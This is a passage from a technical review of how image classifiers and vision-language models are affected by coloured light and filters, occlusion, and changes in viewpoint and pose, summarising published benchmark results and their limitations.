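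The five settings ran from 2,850 kelvin (orange light) to 7,500 kelvin (blue light), and one of them was usually close to correct. The ten-point average loss therefore includes images with almost no tint, and the strongest tints probably caused a larger loss. The two processing styles also changed contrast and saturation, so colour may not explain the whole loss.

Afifi and Brown also tested images developed from raw data, in case the simulation itself was at fault. They collected 518 raw files of objects from ten categories and produced 15,098 test images from them. A version of AlexNet trained on the ten categories scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with other settings. A smaller network fell from 46.7% to 40.4%. These drops of about six points confirm that wrong white balance lowers accuracy, though they are smaller than the simulated drop. The two sets contain different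 pictures and categories, so this comparison can't show how accurate the simulation was.

Training on simulated errors raised AlexNet's score on the wrongly balanced raw images from 73.4% to 78.8%. Ordinary jitter that added random amounts to the channels raised it almost as much, to 77.9%, despite producing unrealistic colours. Training may not have to imitate the tint exactly if it discourages the network from relying on exact colours.

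Better networks also lose less accuracy. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, set the red channel to zero, a crude stand-in for a filter that passes no red. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 60.6%, while a large EfficientNet trained with extra unlabelled images fell only from 86.8% to 82.7%. The ten-point losses from 2019 are therefore a poor estimate for current models.

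### Colour constancy in networks and people

Colour constancy is the ability to judge a surface's colour correctly when the light changes. For example, a red mug still looks red to a person who carries it from a sunny garden into a lamp-lit kitchen. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this directly, by having them name an object's surface colour rather than the object.

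One study used rendered images of a small room in which an object floated in front of a wall with six coloured patches. The object could have any of 2,115 shapes and any of 1,600 surface colours, taken from a standard set of painted samples called Munsell chips. The light came from 279 natural spectra. Rendering with full spectra rather than three channels avoided the errors of channel scaling. A small network with five main layers picked the right chip out of 1,600 in 76% of new images. A network with the same design, trained under only one illuminant, almost never picked the right chip when the light changed.

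The main test used four new lights, all equally far from neutral. Yellow and blue lay on the daylight range, the path from yellowish to bluish along which natural light mostly varies. Red and green lay off to either side of it. The team scored the results with a constancy index:

index = 1 − (error in the chosen colour) / (colour shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts a surface's colour by 10 units and the network's choice is off by 2, the index is 0.8. A network that does not correct for the light scores about 0. The average was 0.86 under the yellow light and 0.64 under the red light, which was the furthest from any light in training.

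This result matters for filters because many of them lie outside the daylight range, including green bottle glass and the magenta sheets used on stage lamps. The test lights were also mild, at 10 units from neutral, and the smallest difference people can notice is about 2.3 units. A strong red lamp shifts colours much further, so the same network would probably do worse than 0.64 under one.

Flachot and colleagues also tested the standard correction in cameras, which estimates the colour of the light and divides each channel by it. Even when given the true colour of the light, this correction left a typical error of 2.9 units and an index of 0.65. One reason is that light bounces off the walls and reaches different parts of the object with different colours. The network's typical error was zero, but the comparison favours the network. Neighbouring chips are about 7.3 units apart, so many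 of the corrected colours would have been exactly right if they had also been rounded to the nearest chip.

The networks depended heavily on the background. When the team cut out an object under coloured light and pasted it into the same room under neutral light, the typical index fell below zero for all five network designs, including ResNet-50. The networks treated the tint as the object's own colour. People would probably fail at this too, since nothing around the object shows the colour of the light on it. A coloured spotlight on one object, or tinted glass in front of it, creates much the same conflict between the light on the object and the light on its surroundings.

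*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) reviews experiments in which people kept surface colours fairly stable while judging the colour of the light poorly. It suggests that people may compare surfaces with one another instead of first estimating the colour of the light as cameras do. Software that makes this estimate can also be misled by changes in brightness. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, networks gave different colour estimates for two identically coloured lamps in different positions because the brightness of the scene had changed.

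More recently, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks with people on shades of grey in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*. Volunteers saw a rendered scene with one grey patch in shadow and another under a lamp, and adjusted the second patch until its surface looked as light as the first. They scored 1 if they matched the surfaces perfectly and 0 if they matched only the amount of light reaching the eye.

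The network's average score was 0.79, and the average for the seven people in the analysis was 0.38, although the paper gives 0.32 for them elsewhere. The score is logarithmic. If the lamp gives the second patch four times as much light as the first, and the first patch reflects 40%, a score of 0 means choosing a surface that reflects 10%. A score of 0.38 means choosing one that reflects about 17%, and 0.79 means about 30%.

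The network did better partly because it had trained on more than 100,000 scenes of the same artificial kind. People and the network also used different clues. Making the contrast around the patches uninformative cut people's score to 0.09 but barely changed the network's. Removing the shadows from the floor hurt the network's performance but had little effect on people's. A network can therefore beat people on average and still fail in scenes where people do well. The experiment didn't involve coloured light, so its scores can't be applied to tints.

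### Building hue changes into a network

A network can be designed to handle colour changes through its structure instead of learning about them from examples. An ordinary convolutional network already handles changes in position this way, because it slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to hue.

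Their first layer uses each detector in several versions, usually three, with its colours rotated by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A detector for a red curve thus gets a green and a blue counterpart with the same shape. If *H* is the rotation, *x* a patch of the image and *w* the detector, then

(*H*·*x*) · *w* = *x* · (*H*⁻¹·*w*)

Rotating the hues in the image has the same effect as rotating the detector the other way. When every hue turns by 120 degrees, the three responses change places. The rotations form a group, so each can be undone. Later layers track the order of the responses, which makes the features equivariant. Taking the largest response at the end makes the output invariant, as in the robot controller with built-in brightness shifts.

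Lengyel and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in red, green or blue. The network had to classify both the digit and its colour. The 1,514 training images were spread very unevenly over the 30 combinations of digit and colour, so some digits were common in one colour and rare in another. The equivariant network scored 91.4% on a balanced test set, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network of about the same size. Most of the gain came from the rare combinations, because the equivariant network could use what it had learned about a red 4 to recognise a blue one.

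Two colour-invariant networks did far worse. One received greyscale images and scored 24.2%, and the other took the largest response over the three hues and scored 29.4%. A network that recognised every digit but had to guess among three colours would score 33.3%, so both were close to the best score possible without colour.

### What greyscale removes

Converting images to greyscale removes hue as a source of error, often with little loss of accuracy. In Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, the error rates of classifiers trained with greyscale and colour images differed by less than 1.2 points on each of six photo collections. Greyscale was slightly better for cars and pets, which people recognise mainly by shape. The loss of accuracy is much larger when colour is part of the answer, as with the coloured digits.

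Greyscale also offers only limited protection against filters. If the grey value is the average of the three channels, the red mug at (0.60, 0.20, 0.15) and a blue one at (0.15, 0.20, 0.60) both have a grey value of 0.32. Hue rotation leaves this average unchanged, so a network that receives only grey values is exactly invariant to it. Behind the bluish filter from the earlier example, however, the red mug's grey value falls to 0.145 and the blue one's to 0.235. The two greys now differ clearly, so a pattern painted in those colours, invisible in greyscale without the filter, would appear.

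### Equivariance, jitter and real tints

The table shows how networks did on flower photographs and on ImageNet, first with unaltered images and then on average across hue shifts all around the colour circle. The equivariant networks use three rotations in every layer.

| Network | Flowers, unaltered | Flowers, hue-shifted | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, hue-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
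| Equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Equivariant, with colour jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

Hue shifts reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on flowers to a fifth of its normal level. Equivariance alone recovered only part of the loss, because the equivariant network is accurate for shifts of exactly 120 or 240 degrees but less accurate for those in between. Jitter recovered nearly all of the loss, as expected, since it included hue shifts like those in the test. These results do not show how the same networks would perform under a real lamp.

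On ImageNet, full equivariance lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost three points, because a network with extra versions of each detector must have fewer different detectors to stay the same size. Limiting equivariance to the first two of four stages avoided this loss, giving 70.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.3% on hue-shifted ones.

Rotation can also produce impossible colours. Rotating pure red, (1, 0, 0), by 60 degrees gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), but a pixel can't have a negative blue value. Lengyel and colleagues move such values to the nearest valid colour, which makes the equivariance approximate. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette avoid the problem by shifting the hue of the input image rather than the detectors, and cut the equivariance error by a factor of more than 1,000. They also built networks that are equivariant to changes in saturation or brightness.

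One of their tests used real tints instead of simulated ones. The same kind of tissue varies in colour between hospitals because they prepare and scan samples differently. The team trained networks on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. A saturation-equivariant network mislabelled 16.1% of the test images, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 28.8% for the hue-equivariant network of Lengyel and colleagues. In this test, building in a colour change helped only when it resembled the actual variation between hospitals.

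Coloured filters correspond to channel scaling. Scaling by positive constants also forms a group, since dividing undoes multiplying. Taking logarithms turns the scaling into addition, because log(*k* × *p*) = log *k* + log *p*. Lengyel and colleagues describe an earlier design, the offset-equivariant network, that uses this to handle a uniform change in the colour of the light. This approach suits tinted glass better than hue rotation does, as far as the three-constant approximation holds. A filter that passes no red is outside the group because nothing can undo multiplication by zero.

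### Tests on current models

Few tests of current models appear to use physical filters or tinted glass. Studies from 2025 and 2026 more often use rendered light or coloured lamps, and they usually change the brightness or direction of the light along with its colour.

The newest of them, *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026), tested how well 12 open-weight VLMs and 420 people judged materials, using rendered objects that varied in how shiny or metallic they were. In the simplest task, they decided which of two objects had the same material as a third. When the lighting differed, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape differed instead, people did better, at 83.1% to 74.1%. Two older LLaVA models did no better than guessing.

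The best open model can thus match people at seeing past a change in lighting, at least for gloss and metal. The result is weaker evidence about tints, because each of the six lighting set-ups was a panorama of a real place with its own colours, brightness and directions of light, and the published scores don't separate the effects of these. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests colour more directly, with a task on whether a VLM can recognise a surface's own colour under different lights. Such questions need careful wording. If a white wall stands under a red lamp, "What colour is the wall?" has two defensible answers, white for the paint and red for the light reaching the camera.

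Robot studies use coloured lamps more often. Watanabe and colleagues trained a small robot model in simulation under ordinary light, then tested it under a spotlight with a random colour, brightness, height and beam width. Its success rate fell from 81.2% to 15.4% on one set of tasks, from 89.4% to 7.8% on a second and from 58.4% to 22.4% on a third. A second model, trained on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, lost at most two percentage points under such spotlights. On a real robot arm, however, the same kind of training left the model unable to reliably tell a red ball from a blue one.

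Leaving only the hue changes out of training worked better. The real arm then did well under ordinary light, and it picked the ball of the right colour in 88.8% of trials under a coloured spotlight that the team chose because it was difficult. Coloured light alters the hues in an image, so the model handled a change that its training had left out. However, the camera's automatic white balance was on throughout and may have removed part of the tint.

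*ThinkingVLA* (2026) used a programmable LED to light a real robot's whole workspace in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. Every method did notably worse on two tasks that involved finding particular blocks, whose appearance changed greatly with the light. Each task had only five trials per colour. The results combine all five colours into one success rate, so a robot that always failed under blue light and always succeeded under the others would score 80%.

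## Occlusion

An occluder removes evidence about the object behind it and adds evidence about itself. A grey card in front of a mug mostly removes evidence. A cat in front of the mug may hide the same pixels, but it also adds fur, ears and eyes, which are evidence for the label "cat".

An occluder hides part of an object and adds visual detail of its own. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) compared these two effects in *OASIC*, using photographs of 196 kinds of car. They covered part of each photograph with irregular blobs, filled with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. A classifier trained on unobstructed cars lost more accuracy when the blobs contained foliage or rubble than when the same area was grey, so the extra loss came from the detail that the foliage and rubble added. Attention maps showed that the image regions with the most influence on the network's features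 stayed on the car when the blobs were grey, but often moved to the foliage or rubble.

Test designs differ in both what they remove and what they add.

| Occluder | Evidence removed | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Blank square | One compact region | Straight edges and a flat colour |
| Dropped patches | Many small regions across the image | Many edges in a regular grid |
| Textured box | One compact region | A pattern that may resemble another category |
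| Pasted object | A region with an irregular outline | A recognisable second object, often out of place |
| Fence or foliage | Thin strips across the whole object | Edges almost everywhere |
| Real object in a photograph | Whatever happened to be hidden | A plausible neighbour with natural shadows |

An occluder's own appearance can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) hid 40–60% of each vehicle in photographs. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, recognised 92.0% of the vehicles behind white boxes but 79.6% behind cut-out objects. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) covered more than half of each object with boxes. ResNeXt-50, a newer network, scored 57.4% with black boxes and 26.7% with zebra-striped ones. Zebra was one of the 23 possible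 answers, so the stripes may have been direct evidence for a wrong label.

### The visible fraction

The visible fraction is the share of an object's pixels that remain in view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, measured it by rendering simulated rooms twice from the same camera position, with and without the occluder:

visible fraction = (object's pixels with the occluder) / (object's pixels without it)

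If a dog covers 7,000 pixels in the first image and 10,000 in the second, its visible fraction is 0.7. The second rendering leaves out only the chosen occluder, so a dog half hidden by another object, such as a sofa, can still have a visible fraction of 1.

Some studies report how much of the whole image is covered rather than how much of the object, and the two figures aren't interchangeable. A black square over half of the image might hide all of a small dog or none of it, whereas small squares scattered over half of the image hide about half of the dog wherever it stands.

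The visible fraction also doesn't depend on which part is hidden. An occluder over 30% of a dog's flank leaves the head, legs and tail visible, and the remaining fur shows roughly what the hidden part looks like. An occluder of the same size over the head hides the ears, eyes and muzzle. A person could probably recognize a dog in both cases, but could perhaps identify the breed only in the first.

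In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues used a separate network to estimate how much information about the foreground each patch of an image held, and ranked the patches accordingly. In one test they hid the top-ranked patches that together held half of this information, and in another they hid the bottom-ranked patches that held half. The accuracy of the classifier DeiT-B fell from 81.7% on whole images to about 70% in both tests. The hidden area alone predicts this drop poorly, because the bottom-ranked patches cover at least as much area as the top-ranked ones, and often far more. Half of the information can lie in a tenth of the pixels.

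To find out why a model fails, a tester can change one property of the occluder at a time:

- **Position and part.** Moving an occluder of fixed size from the flank to the head shows which parts the model relies on. For robots, the choice of object matters too: in *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), hiding the object to be grasped did more harm than hiding the container it had to go into.
- **Texture.** Changing the filling from grey to foliage, with the outline fixed, measures the effect of the added evidence.
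- **Depth order.** Placing the same occluder beside or behind the object adds its evidence without hiding anything. When it belongs in front, it should look that way. Zhang and colleagues put it between the camera and the object, with a minimum gap, and ruled out positions where it cut into other furniture.

The occluder's category matters as well. If one cat hides another, a model can answer "cat" correctly without using the hidden animal at all.

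### When the answer can no longer be recovered

Like a strong corruption, an occluder can remove all the information needed to identify an object. Researchers usually test people to find out when this happens. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted animals, furniture and other objects onto 500 photographs of five kinds of vehicle, hiding 60–80% of the vehicle in most of them. People were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for VGG-16 and 50.0% for AlexNet, so the pictures still contained enough information to identify the vehicles.

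The human score is somewhat inflated. People could type any name, and the team excluded about a fifth of the answers because they fit none of the five categories or more than one. Counting all of those as wrong would lower the score to about 73%, which is still above VGG-16's.

Kassaw and colleagues found a much smaller gap with newer networks. They took pictures of 23 kinds of object, mostly animals, from videos in which other things really blocked the view. Twenty people labelled 200 pictures each, and the team excluded the two least accurate. The best network was Swin, a vision transformer trained in this study with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

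| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

Swin lost 16.8 points between the first and last columns, 2.1 more than the 14.7 points people lost on the same pictures. Human accuracy is only an estimate of what is possible, since a model could use details that people overlook. The team also removed small and blurred pictures, using cut-offs that let the best networks reach about 90% on unobstructed objects, so the gap between Swin and people may not be as small on ordinary video.

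### Dropped patches and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, its features. It then repeatedly updates each patch using the others, a step called attention:

new features of patch *i* = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ × *v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ holds the information from patch *j*, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so a blank patch can receive a weight close to zero. A convolutional network can't adjust its detectors this way. The edges of a black square can set off many detectors, and later layers mix those responses with the responses to the object.

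Naseer and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers by dividing ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and turning randomly chosen ones black. With half of the patches black, the convolutional ResNet50 scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, scored 70%, so the visible half held enough information, and ResNet50's low score must have come largely from the way it handles the black squares. With 90% of the patches black, the larger DeiT-B still scored 37%.

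The black squares lined up with the transformers' patches, which might have made the squares unusually easy to ignore. The team therefore shifted the squares so that none lined up. The transformers kept their general advantage, although one of them, ViT-L, performed considerably worse. The advantage was smaller when the images had a few very large squares, probably because these often hid the whole object.

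Attention may not be the main cause of the transformers' robustness, because the networks also differed in training. DeiT was trained on many randomly altered images. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact*, a Vision Sciences Society poster by King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), describes a test in which horizontal lines hid about a quarter of each of 80 objects. Transformers were far more robust than standard convolutional networks such as ResNet, but so was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Modern design or training can apparently provide much of the same robustness without attention.

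The poster also compares black lines with lines that blend into the object or the background. The standard convolutional networks did much better with the blended lines, while the transformers and newer convolutional networks did about equally well with both. A low score on black lines may therefore partly reflect the lines' appearance, not just how much of the object they hide. The abstract gives no accuracies, so the size of these differences is unknown.

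### Computed and real occluders

Computed occluders are easy to make, and the tester knows exactly what they hide. Kassaw and colleagues tested whether networks rank in the same order under computed occluders as under real ones. They compared 14 combinations of network and training method under real occlusion and five computed kinds: white, black, noisy and striped boxes, and pasted objects. A statistical test showed that the six rankings agreed far more than chance would explain, and the team concluded that computed occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models.

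That conclusion is too strong for individual networks. With up to half of the object hidden, ViT-B ranked eighth under real occlusion, scoring 65.9%, but last under all five kinds of computed occlusion, scoring between 36.3% and 42.9%. The test only rules out that the rankings are unrelated, and one badly misplaced network among fourteen barely affects the result.

The accuracies carry over even less well from computed to real occlusion. On the full test set, with more than half of the object hidden, Swin with Mixup scored 59.7% under real occlusion and between 73.1% and 79.3% under the computed kinds. But the same network scored 77.2% on the pictures chosen for the human study, from which the team had removed small and blurred ones. Much of the apparent effect of real occlusion may therefore come from other flaws in the video frames.

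A method that improves recognition of objects behind blank masks can worsen it when the masks are replaced by other objects. Zhu and colleagues added a memory to AlexNet, designed to restore the features of a whole object from those of a partly hidden one. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when blank masks hid part of the object. When other objects were pasted over it instead, the combined system scored 46.0%, below the 50.0% of AlexNet alone.

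### Giving the network a model of occluders

Kortylewski and colleagues built a network that can treat part of an image as something in the way. It first learns which features to expect at each position for each category, such as wheels near the bottom of a car. A separate occluder model learns the features of random pictures without any of the target objects. For each position *p*, the network compares how well the category explains the features (*E*ₚ) with how well the occluder model does (*O*ₚ), and keeps the better value:

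score = Σ max(*E*ₚ, *O*ₚ)

For example, suppose a tree covers one of four positions on a car, and scores closer to zero mean a better fit. The three visible positions each score −1 for "car" and −3 for "bus". The covered position scores −12 for "car" and −4 for "bus". Without an occluder model, "bus" wins, −13 to −15. If an occluder model instead gives the covered position a score of −2 for both classes, the totals become −5 for "car" and −11 for "bus", so "car" wins.

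CompositionalNet is a network trained on unobstructed vehicles and tested on photographs with real occlusion. When 60–80% of the vehicle was hidden, CompositionalNet's accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 63.0% for VGG-16. Only 73 photographs were in that group, so the difference amounts to 17 photographs.

In the later test by Kassaw and colleagues, CompositionalNet scored 44.0% on the human-study pictures when more than half of the object was hidden, the lowest of the networks. It was already second to last when nothing was hidden, with 67.9%, so occlusion explains only part of its poor result. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that their scenes and categories were too varied for the network's design. CompositionalNet stores a few typical layouts per category, which suits rigid vehicles better than animals that crouch, turn and stretch.

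### Fences, foliage and patch size

Thin occluders are a particular problem for networks that divide images into patches. Suppose an image measures 224 by 224 pixels and half of it is hidden. If the hidden half consists of whole 16-by-16-pixel patches, 98 of the 196 patches remain clear. If it consists of randomly chosen single pixels, the chance that even a 4-by-4 patch is clear is (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. The image has only 3,136 patches of that size, so most such images contain no clear patch. Attention can't avoid the occluder by giving some patches less weight, because every patch contains both object and occluder.

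Kassaw and colleagues found that Swin, whose patches measure 4 by 4 pixels, fell further behind people when the occluding squares were 4 pixels wide or smaller than when they were 8 or 16. Grids and slanted lines also widened the gap compared with solid boxes, by about nine points when 70–90% of the object was hidden. Each of these two experiments had only 250 human answers, spread over several occluders and levels of occlusion, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

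*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares scattered and solid occluders using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Averaged over severities, a model with 90 million parameters kept 44–47% of its accuracy on unobstructed images under simulated snow and rain, and 59–69% under three kinds of blackout. A CLIP model with 1.88 billion parameters kept 69–71% under snow and rain and 79–84% under blackout. Model size may not explain all of this difference, because the larger model also received images with twice the width and height, which leaves more detail visible between the flakes.

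### What erasing parts of training images teaches

Random erasing blanks out part of each training image so a network can't depend on one feature, such as a car's badge. Kortylewski and colleagues trained VGG-16 with blank squares and tested it on 306 photographs of vehicles that were 40–60% hidden by real objects. Its accuracy rose from 78.8% to 87.5%. Training with white, noisy and textured boxes and pasted objects raised it to 89.9%. For these vehicles, then, most of the benefit came from learning to use whatever remained visible.

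Blank squares don't teach a network to ignore misleading texture, however. CutMix instead pastes part of one training photograph into another. In the study by Kassaw and colleagues, it raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy on images partly covered by the zebra-striped boxes from 26.7% to 48.4%, but accuracy under real occlusion fell slightly, from 49.6% to 48.0%. The pasted rectangles look more like the textured test boxes than like real obstructions, such as a branch in front of a parrot.

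Gijzen and colleagues instead removed the misleading texture before classification. Their software compares each picture with images of unobstructed cars, paints the regions that look unusual grey, and then selects from networks trained with different amounts of grey. Averaged over all levels of occlusion, accuracy was 18.5 points higher than for a network trained directly on foliage. However, the software's score for locating foliage fell from 95.6 with 20% of the image covered to 66.8 with 80% covered, on a scale where 50 means guessing.

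### Vision-language models and hidden objects

Researchers can ask a VLM about the hidden part of an object, or let it answer that it can't tell. In the rooms rendered by Zhang and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about a chair's size becomes "Cannot determine" if a cabinet hides more than 95% of the chair. Human reviewers removed questions about partly hidden objects when they couldn't reliably work out the answer.

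GPT-5.4 answered 59.0% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 21.1% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.3% and 51.4% on the same two measures. Asking models to check visibility first made them more cautious in general. GPT-5-mini's score on unanswerable questions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its score on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

*REVEAL* (2026) distinguishes amodal completion, which produces a picture of the whole object, including the parts an occluder hides, from amodal segmentation, which produces only the object's full outline. There may be several reasonable answers, because a visible car bonnet could belong to a short car or a long one. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) reports that using a VLM's general knowledge to guide completion improved recognition of occluded objects by 2.92%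 over earlier methods.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested whether models can infer what is hidden, with questions like how many tyres a partly hidden truck has. They added a computer-generated object to each photograph, so they knew what was behind it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 22 VLMs, averaged 62.2% over five kinds of question, compared with 89.6% for three volunteers. When the models chose the right description of a complete object from four options, their average accuracy fell from 57.3% with less than a fifth of the object hidden to 36.8% with at least two fifths hidden. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

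Counting gives a more precise test if the objects form a regular pattern. In *CAPTURe*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) covered part of such patterns, for example a tray of bread rolls, with a black box and asked VLMs for the total number of objects, including the hidden ones. The error is the difference between the true count and the model's answer, divided by their sum, so answering 16 when there are 20 gives an error of 4/36, or 11%.

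GPT-4o's average error in counting objects in 924 real photographs was 13.3%, and it rose to 14.8% when a box covered some of the objects, so most of its error was not due to occlusion. The box raised Qwen2-VL's error more, from 19.0% to 29.3%. People had an error of 3.8% on a sample of the covered photographs. A program that counts only visible objects had an error of 10.3% on photographs it hadn't trained on, which was lower than the vision-language models' errors.

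Newer models still have difficulty counting even when nothing is covered. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count for only 51% of the test photographs from the collection Pothiraj and colleagues used, but for 96% of computer-drawn dot patterns.

When a test has no unobstructed version, it is easy to mistake a counting error for a failure to handle occlusion. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested models on counting the cubes in towers where some cubes hid others. GPT-5.5 was right 33.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 18.7%, compared with 68.8% for people. But both models did worse (28.3% and 7.3%, respectively) at counting connected groups of cells in a grid, which involves no occlusion.

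## Viewpoint, orientation, position and size

An object can also hide parts of itself. When someone turns a mug around, the handle disappears behind the body, and a picture printed on the far side may come into view. A program that has only a photograph taken before the turn can't recover that picture, because the photograph doesn't show it. The same program can easily move the mug to the left, or rotate or shrink the whole photograph.

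### Planar and three-dimensional changes

A planar change rearranges or resizes the contents of a finished image. Shifts, flips, scaling and rotations within the image plane are all planar, and in each case a pixel's new position depends only on its old one. For example, a quarter turn about the centre moves the pixel at (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), whatever the image shows.

The effect of a three-dimensional change on an image depends on the shape and distance of everything in the scene. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the image than distant ones, and some surfaces come into view while others become hidden. Testers therefore need three-dimensional models or new photographs to produce these changes.

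| Change in the scene | Closest planar change | What the imitation gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera rolls to one side | Rotation | Only the corners of the frame |
| Lorry tips over | Rotation | The road and sky turn as well |
| Mug slides along a shelf | Shift | The shelf moves too, and the mug shows exactly the same side |
| Camera moves further away | Shrinking | Perspective, and the surroundings that come into view |
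| Camera moves above the mug | None | Everything that was out of sight before |

Flipping an image simulates few real conditions other than a mirror reflection, and it can change the correct answer, as it did for questions about left and right in VLM-RobustBench.

### How subsampling breaks shift invariance

When an object moves, the features of a convolutional layer move with it. Most networks then subsample, keeping the features at only some positions to save computation. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) uses a repeating row of zeros and ones to show how subsampling can stop the features from moving with the object. Four pixels are enough to show this if a pixel shifted off one end of the row reappears at the other.

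| | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Larger value in each pair | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same step with blur | 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Many classifiers average the remaining features before assigning a label. Without blur, moving the pattern by one pixel doubles this average. Moving it by two pixels would leave the average unchanged, because the pairs would contain the same values as before. Each further halving of the resolution doubles this distance, so the features of a network with five halvings move exactly with the image only when the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels.

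Zhang's remedy is to blur the features slightly before discarding any positions. In ResNet-50, two shifted copies of a photograph then got the same label up to 2.1 percentage points more often, while doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Vision transformers have a similar problem, because cutting an image into patches amounts to subsampling in steps of a whole patch. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that a realistic one-pixel shift, in which new scenery enters at the edge, significantly changed the features of about 40% of test images in two widely used vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

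### Unusual poses and ObjectNet

People usually photograph objects from the front and the right way up. *Objaverse* (2022), a collection of three-dimensional models, notes that few people would photograph a television from behind.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for object poses that classifiers get wrong. They placed 30 realistic 3D models of vehicles and street objects against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time on familiar views. When the objects appeared at random angles, positions and distances, its median accuracy per object was 3.09%.

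That low figure reflects distance as well as orientation, since some random poses put the object far away and the correct answers came mostly from poses near the camera. In tests that changed only one angle at a time, starting from poses the classifier had got right, turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could produce a wrong label.

Alcorn and colleagues also tried three brightness levels and found that accuracy typically differed by at most 2.29 points between them. This is weak evidence that brightness matters little, because accuracy was only about 3% and could hardly fall further.

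*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested viewpoint with real photographs. Online workers photographed objects with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Most objects were centred and unobstructed, which should have made them easier to recognise than those in ImageNet, but models' performance was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks.

Part of this drop was unrelated to viewpoint. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that many photographs contained several objects and that the models received the whole scene. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that cropping each picture to its labelled object would still leave a gap of at least 15%, even under generous assumptions. The remaining gap can't be attributed to viewpoint either, because ObjectNet changes backgrounds, rotations and objects at the same time.

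### Which changes do the most harm

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) separated these factors by rendering more than 7 million images. They used 50 three-dimensional object models from each of 54 categories and varied pose, position, size, background and lighting colour. Each factor had a usual setting, such as upright for pose. The team further trained 11 existing vision models on images with the usual settings, then tested them on new objects with one factor changed.

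| Factor changed | Average accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 1 |
| Colour of the light | 79.5% | 0.96 |
| Position | 76.4% | 0.92 |
| Size | 62.5% | 0.76 |
| Background | 60.6% | 0.73 |
| Pose | 32.7% | 0.40 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in position and light colour did little harm because shifting or recolouring a finished picture imitates them well, and training commonly includes such edits. No such edit imitates a change in pose. Size is less clear-cut, since software can shrink a whole picture but not the object alone against an unchanged background.

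The explanation is plausible, but the ranking also depends on how far the team varied each factor, and turning a chair can't be measured on the same scale as changing the colour of a lamp.

The type of network made little difference to how well models handled changes in pose. All 11 models lost between 46 and 56 points, including CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. MAE was unusually sensitive to light colour and position, losing 14.6 and 17.7 points respectively. It had learned by filling in missing parts of images, which requires attention to such details.

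### Whether robustness transfers

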